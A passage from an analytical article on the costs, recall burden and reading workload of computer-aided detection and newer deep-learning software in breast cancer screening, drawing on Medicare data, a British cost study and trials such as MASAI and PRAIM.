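| 2015 cohort study | US women screened with CAD | Fees | More than $400 million |
| 2014 research letter | Medicare patients, if all had CAD | Fees, follow-up tests and DCIS treatment | More than $67 million |
| Medicare spending in 2008 | Medicare patients screened with CAD | Fees | $33.7 million |

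None of them includes the women's own time or anxiety.

### CAD's share of Medicare's screening costs

Cary Gross and his colleagues at Yale estimated in 2013 that breast cancer screening cost Medicare $1.08 billion a year. Health Imaging divides this into $723 million for screening and $359 million for further tests. Medicare spent about $411 million of this on women over 75, although the US Preventive Services Task Force had found too little evidence in 2009 to judge whether screening helps them. If all Medicare screening used CAD, the software and its consequences would account for about 6% of the $1.08 billion.

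A second Yale study, led by Brigid Killelea, compared about 137,000 Medicare patients from 2001–2002 with about 133,000 from 2008–2009. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Increased Breast Cancer Screening Costs in Medicare Population* reports that the share of all women, screened or not, who had a screening mammogram with CAD rose from 3.2% to 33.1%. Spending on screening and follow-up rose from $76 to $112 per woman. The incidence of early-stage cancer rose from 2.45 to 2.57 per 1,000 women a year, but this increase could be due to chance. Tumour size and stage did not change significantly.

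CAD cannot account for most of the additional $36. According to C-HIT's *Medicare Costs For Breast Cancer Screenings Soar, But Benefits Remain Unclear*, a digital mammogram cost $115 and a film mammogram $73. The share of women screened digitally rose by 28 percentage points, which at an extra $42 each adds about $12 per woman. CAD use rose by 30 percentage points, which at $12 each adds less than $4 per woman, or about a tenth of the increase.

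The biopsy rate also fell, from 2.0% to 1.7%, even though CAD had spread to most screening mammograms. Much else changed over those years, so the drop doesn't show that CAD prevented biopsies, and the flat cancer rates are weak evidence about the effect of CAD by itself.

### Replacing a second reader

In Britain CAD would replace one of two readers, which would save money before the costs of CAD itself are counted. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* (Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues, 2011) used the results of CADET II to compare a single reader using CAD with double reading. The two methods had found nearly the same number of cancers, so the study compared their costs. The table shows the difference in cost per 1,000 women, in 2007–08 prices.

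| Cost | Units screening 30,000–40,000 women a year | Units screening 5,000–20,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −£1,176 | −£1,176 |
| Equipment and upgrades | £475 | £764 |
| Maintenance | £144 | £217 |
| Training | £20 | £20 |
| Tests after additional recalls | £764 | £764 |
| Total | £227 | £590 |

Recalls rose by five per 1,000 women in the trial, and Guerriero and colleagues estimated that each recalled woman's tests cost an average of £153. The original table lists £717 for tests in the smaller units, but the published total of £590 adds up only if that figure is £764.

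Excluding the cost of these tests, CAD saves a large unit £537 per 1,000 women, enough to pay for 3.5 additional recalls. It saves a small unit £175, enough for about one. CAD lost money in large units because it led to only one or two more recalls per 1,000 women than the savings could pay for, and in small units because it led to about four more.

The saving on reading also depends on how much the readers are paid. CAD would save large units £320 per 1,000 women if all the readers were radiologists, but would cost an additional £849 if they were all lower-paid staff, such as specially trained radiographers. When the researchers varied their assumptions together, CAD had an 8% chance of saving money in large units and a 4% chance in small ones.

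Even those odds may be too high, because the analysis assumes each reader takes 58.5 seconds per case, with or without CAD. In the study by Khoo and colleagues, CAD added 20 seconds per case. At the £71.35 an hour that Guerriero and colleagues assume for readers, the extra time would cost another £396 per 1,000 women and raise the total in large units to about £620. The analysis also leaves out arbitration.

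These sums are small for a national programme. At the time, British units screened about 1.9 million women a year, so replacing the second reader with CAD everywhere would have cost £0.4 million to £1.1 million more. A shortage of radiologists could justify that expense.

### Women recalled without cancer

Guerriero and colleagues note that recall causes anxiety and stress, which may lead to further healthcare costs, but their model doesn't include these effects. If each recalled woman worried for a week, the 2007 study's estimate would mean three years of worry in total for each additional cancer found, compared with less than six months using the estimate from Morton and colleagues.

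The risk of a needless recall also accumulates, because women are screened repeatedly. At the seven facilities, the chance that a woman without cancer would be recalled rose from 9.8% to 12.8% per mammogram. If each result were independent, the chance of at least one needless recall over ten mammograms would rise from 64% to 75%. Both of these ten-mammogram figures are probably too high, because some women's mammograms are always hard to read, and those women are likely to be needlessly recalled more than once.

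A false alarm could make a woman either less or more likely to attend her next mammogram. Suppose one in ten of the 31 women recalled because of CAD skipped the next round. At the usual detection rate of 4.15 per 1,000, about 0.013 cancers would go undetected in that round. This loss is minor if CAD finds 0.197 additional cancers per 1,000 women, but if CAD finds only 0.05, it would offset about a quarter of the gain.

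### A break-even case

An aid is worth using if the benefit of the additional cancers exceeds the harm of the additional false positives and the cost of running it. Per 1,000 women, the condition is

*D* × *B* > *F* × *H* + *S*

Here *D* is the number of additional cancers detected and *B* the average benefit of detecting one. *F* is the number of additional false positives and *H* the cost of each, including tests and anxiety. *S* is the cost of the software and the reading time. Guerriero and colleagues apply the same test using the amount a health service would pay to detect one more cancer. If an aid detects no additional cancers, *D* is zero, and the aid can pass the test only if it saves money.

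ECRI's estimate, which is favourable to CAD in the United States, is 0.5 additional cancers and about 12 additional false positives per 1,000 women. Suppose that each false positive costs $500 and that the $12,000 fee covers the radiologist's time. The total cost per 1,000 women is then $6,000 + $12,000 = $18,000, so CAD is worthwhile only if detecting an additional cancer is worth at least $36,000. Although the fee does no medical harm, it makes up two-thirds of the cost because insurers pay it for every woman.

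At the same prices, the 2007 study's estimate of 0.197 additional cancers and 31 recalls raises the break-even value to about $140,000. A gain of 0.05 cancers raises it to $550,000. Under the 2015 study's best estimate, CAD does not break even at any value.

*B* is much less than the value of a life, because most of these women would have received a diagnosis later and many would have survived anyway. If finding the cancer earlier prevented one death in every 20 cases, the three break-even values would come to $720,000, $2.8 million and $11 million per death prevented. A health system might willingly pay the first amount but be reluctant to pay the last.

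Overdiagnosis of DCIS makes CAD's cost harder to justify. In the Medicare letter, treatment cost about $13,400 for each additional patient with DCIS. If half the additional cancers in ECRI's case were overdiagnosed, detecting each of the others would have to be worth about $85,000 instead of $36,000, not counting any harm from the treatment.

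## Designs that add less reading work

Second-reader CAD adds about 6.4 hours of radiologist time per 1,000 examinations, most of it spent on false marks. Software can reduce this time by placing fewer marks, or by hiding each mark until the reader asks about that spot. It can also score whole examinations so that a programme can decide how many people should read each one. Scoring has produced the largest measured saving, but that saving was measured in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram.

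### Fewer marks

In 2008, Muralidhar and colleagues called for research into reducing false marks while keeping sensitivity high. The table gives an estimate of the time this would save, based on the times per mark measured by Tchou and colleagues and the average number of marks at the Texas cancer centre, with every mark assumed to be false.

| Marks removed | Review time per examination | Hours per 1,000 examinations |
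|---|---|---|
| None | 23 seconds | 6.4 |
| Half the calcification marks | 21 seconds | 5.8 |
| Half the mass marks | 18 seconds | 5.0 |
| Half of both | 16 seconds | 4.4 |
| All | 8.5 seconds | 2.4 |

Halving the number of false marks shortens the review by only about a third, because the radiologist still has to open and look over the CAD images. Most of the time saved comes from mass marks, which take more than twice as long to dismiss as other marks.

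Fewer false marks should also make the remaining marks more credible. If the odds that a marked spot is an overlooked cancer are 1 to 2,000, halving the false marks raises them to 1 to 1,000. A radiologist who recalls women at a 2% chance of cancer would then recall a woman if the spot's appearance was about 20 times, rather than 40 times, as common among overlooked cancers as among harmless marked spots.

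The simplest way to remove marks is to raise the software's threshold, but this also removes some correct ones. Suppose a higher threshold loses a tenth of the correct marks on overlooked cancers. Khoo's readers acted on two of nine such marks, or 22%. They would have to act on about 25% of the remaining ones to find as many cancers as before. That seems achievable, although radiologists found no more invasive cancers when later versions of CAD reportedly placed fewer false marks. A higher threshold also leaves more examinations without any marks, which may falsely reassure a radiologist who relies on the software.

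How the marks look may matter as well as how many there are. Muralidhar and colleagues describe a study by Hatton and colleagues in which solid, opaque marks disrupted radiologists' visual search, while subtler ones were useful.

### Marks on request

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation designed to help with cancers that a radiologist notices but judges harmless, a problem second-reader CAD is not meant to address. The radiologist clicks on a spot she is already considering. If the software has a mark there, the workstation outlines the region and shows a score for how likely it is to be malignant, coloured from yellow (low) to red (high). She cannot display all the marks at once, so she sees only those in places she clicks.

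Nine people tested it on 120 Dutch screening mammograms. Four were screening radiologists and five were non-radiologists who could read mammograms. In 40 of the women, the original readers had missed a malignant mass that was visible in retrospect. Each person read every case once with the marks available and once without, in separate sessions.

The readers scored each finding from 0 to 100, which let the researchers apply stricter or looser cut-offs to the same readings. The sensitivity in the table is the share of cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over all the cut-offs at which they would have recalled at most 10% of the healthy women. The "formula" column shows the results of averaging each reader's unaided score with the software's score, instead of using the readings with marks.

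| Readers | Sensitivity without marks | Sensitivity with marks on request | Sensitivity with formula | Time without marks | Time with marks on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% | 70.0 s | 72.8 s |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% | 97.0 s | 96.7 s |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% | 84.7 s | 85.9 s |

The overall rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the non-radiologists. Three of the four radiologists improved, and the one with the highest unaided sensitivity got worse. With only four radiologists, the study's test could not have shown a significant result even if all of them had improved. Practice may explain part of the gap between the two groups, because the non-radiologists trained on 60 cases and the radiologists on 10 to 30. The radiologists' sensitivity was higher with the formula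 than with the marks, which suggests they gave the software's score too little weight.

The design added little reading time. Across all nine readers, the increase was 1.2 seconds per examination, which could be due to chance. The radiologists' increase of 2.8 seconds was statistically significant, but it amounts to only about 0.8 hours per 1,000 examinations, an eighth of the time that second-reader CAD adds. These increases were small even though the researchers had set the software to a low threshold, which produced an average of two false marks per normal image, compared with roughly 0.5 for masses in clinical use. The readers left about half of the false marks unopened, and the radiologists among them left 56% unopened.

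Marks shown only on request cannot help with a cancer that the reader never considers. This happened rarely in the test, where readers on average neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 correctly marked regions. It may happen more often in a clinic, because the test encouraged readers to examine spots they would normally pass over. They knew roughly how many cases had cancer, and the researchers told them to record at least one finding in every case that was not obviously normal.

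The test also left out cancers that appear only as calcifications, which the software detects most reliably, and most cases had only one view of each breast. An earlier experiment with similar cases found no significant benefit from ordinary marks when readers had little training. This suggests an advantage for marks on request, but the comparison is indirect because no one in this study used ordinary marks. A low score, or no mark, could also lead a reader to drop a correct suspicion.

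### Sorting whole examinations by score

Muralidhar and colleagues suggested in 2008 that more accurate software might one day read mammograms first and pick out the cases that most needed a radiologist. They cited a system for cervical smears that already let laboratories file some slides without further human review.

How much work such sorting saves depends on how many people read each mammogram. With two readers, 1,000 examinations take 2,000 readings. If the software identifies 800 low-risk examinations and the programme gives each of them one reader, the total falls to 1,200, and someone still reads every examination. In a programme that already uses one reader, the software can reduce the total only if some examinations are not read by anyone. It can also change the order in which the radiologist reads them, or send some to a second radiologist, which adds work.

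The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested sorting in a programme with two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a deep-learning system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. In the Transpara group, examinations scoring 10 had two readers and the rest had one. The software also marked suspicious findings, so the trial did not measure the effect of sorting alone.

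The PRAIM study in Germany kept two readers for every woman and let radiologists choose whether to use a deep-learning system from the company Vara. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. The table shows them next to the MASAI results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

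| Per 1,000 women | MASAI, standard | MASAI, with software | PRAIM, standard | PRAIM, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Invasive cancers detected | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| DCIS or other in situ cancers detected | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Recalls | 19 | 21 | 38 | 37 |
| Readings | 2,075 | 1,155 | At least 2,000 | At least 2,000 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 | No figure | No figure |

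In MASAI the software group needed 44% fewer readings. This would save about 15 hours per 1,000 women at 58.5 seconds per reading, the figure Guerriero and colleagues used for British screening. Neither the small rise in recalls nor the fall in interval cancers was statistically significant. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly did so, with an upper confidence limit of 18%.

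Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this overstates the effect on missed cancers. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with the software, while interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. If interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. Without the software, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Earlier diagnosis could still benefit many of these women, since most of the extra cancers were invasive, small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

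In PRAIM, the software marked examinations much more selectively than older software had. The radiologist still read each examination first. If the radiologist called it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning with the location of the suspicious area. This happened in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 warnings. With the older software, radiologists had to consider thousands of false marks for each additional cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, but every examination also had a second reader, who might have found some of them.

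The evidence that PRAIM's software saves work is weaker. It tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, and radiologists read those in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a tag nor a warning. But examinations tagged as normal are probably easier to read anyway, and the researchers could not time readings done without the software. Eisemann and colleagues also report a 56.7% reduction in workload, but they calculated this by assuming that nobody would read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists who used the software found 20 cancers in those examinations.

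The comparison in PRAIM also depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. Recalls were higher with the software before adjustment (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4) but slightly lower after it. More than half of the gain in detection was DCIS, and the increase in invasive cancers was not significant on its own. Vara staff co-wrote the study.

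Sorting can fail when a cancer gets a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of software that scores mammograms on a ten-point scale. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have had one reader instead of two.

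The threshold can also be wrong for a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British evaluation of Google's software, reports a simulation in which replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32%. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The scores there differed enough from those in the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating. A programme that skipped recalibration could send far too many or far too few examinations to a second reader.

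### Deep-learning software and the single US reader

American radiologists have more reading time to save than they did when CAD arrived because of digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a stack of images through the breast. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* reports that over 90% of certified facilities had tomosynthesis units in 2024 and that these examinations take about twice as long to read as ordinary digital mammograms.

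The largest US result comes from *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated DeepHealth's software at 109 sites in four states. Seven of the nine authors were employees or shareholders of DeepHealth, the manufacturer, and the other two were its consultants. The software gave each examination one of four levels of suspicion and put boxes around suspicious areas. If the radiologist did not recall a woman whose score was above a set threshold, a breast imaging specialist reviewed the images. If the specialist also found them suspicious, the first radiologist reconsidered and made the final decision.

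| Measure | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 370,692 | 208,891 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Recall rate | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| PPV | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Examinations with a specialist's review | None | 8% |

Radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women and recalled six more women, so there were about five false positives for each additional cancer. Morton and colleagues reported 24 for the older software, which was among the more favourable figures. Detection rose by 21.6%, with a confidence interval from 12.9% to 31.0%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Radiologists had access to ImageChecker in both periods, so the gain was in addition to any contribution from the older marks.

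But the design added reading work. If a specialist's review takes as long as a normal reading of a digital mammogram, about 118 seconds, the extra reviews, equal to 8% of examinations, add 2.6 hours per 1,000 examinations. If tomosynthesis doubles the review time, they add 5.2 hours, not far below the 6.4 hours for second-reader CAD. Neither figure includes the time the first radiologist spends on the boxes. Louis and colleagues did not report reading times, and they based their claim of a small added effort on the number of extra reviews.

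The study also shares several weaknesses with the early CAD research. It compared a period without the software to a period with it, and the latter lasted only five months. Nearly every woman was therefore being screened with the software for the first time, when a gain in detection looks largest. Louis and colleagues had too little follow-up to report interval cancers or stage, and their detection rate combines invasive cancer with DCIS. They also could not separate the effect of the software from the effect of a second look by an experienced colleague.

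Other US results are mixed. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, Ambinder and colleagues compared 24,520 tomosynthesis examinations from 2024 and 2025, after the introduction of Transpara, with 21,630 from 2022 and 2023. Neither the recall rate nor the cancer detection rate changed significantly. But if about five cancers were detected per 1,000 examinations, each group would have contained only 110 to 120 detected cancers, and the study could easily have missed a 20% gain in detection. Radiology Business' *AI bolsters breast radiologists’ cancer detection rate, real world study finds* describes a study of more than 100,000 examinations at four sites in which detection rose and recalls did not. It is unclear how independent either study was of the software's maker, though this matters less for Ambinder's result because a manufacturer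 has little reason to want a finding of no benefit.

Deep-learning software has stronger evidence than CAD had when Medicare began paying for it, but the best of that evidence comes from programmes with two readers. MASAI was a randomised trial that measured interval cancers. The US studies of single reading measured recalls and detection, which did not settle whether the older software was useful.

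To cut the number of readings in the United States, a practice would have to let the software clear some women without a radiologist reading their mammograms. In a prospective study of this approach, radiologists read only about a third of examinations, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much.

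In the United States, a team led by Iris Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles, examined how software would perform alone. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* reports a near-perfect negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct. A high value is easy to reach in screening because most women don't have cancer. If five in every 1,000 do, calling every mammogram negative would be correct 99.5% of the time. The software would also have recalled almost twice as many women as the radiologists did, so a practice that used it to clear normal examinations would still need a radiologist to check the many it flagged.
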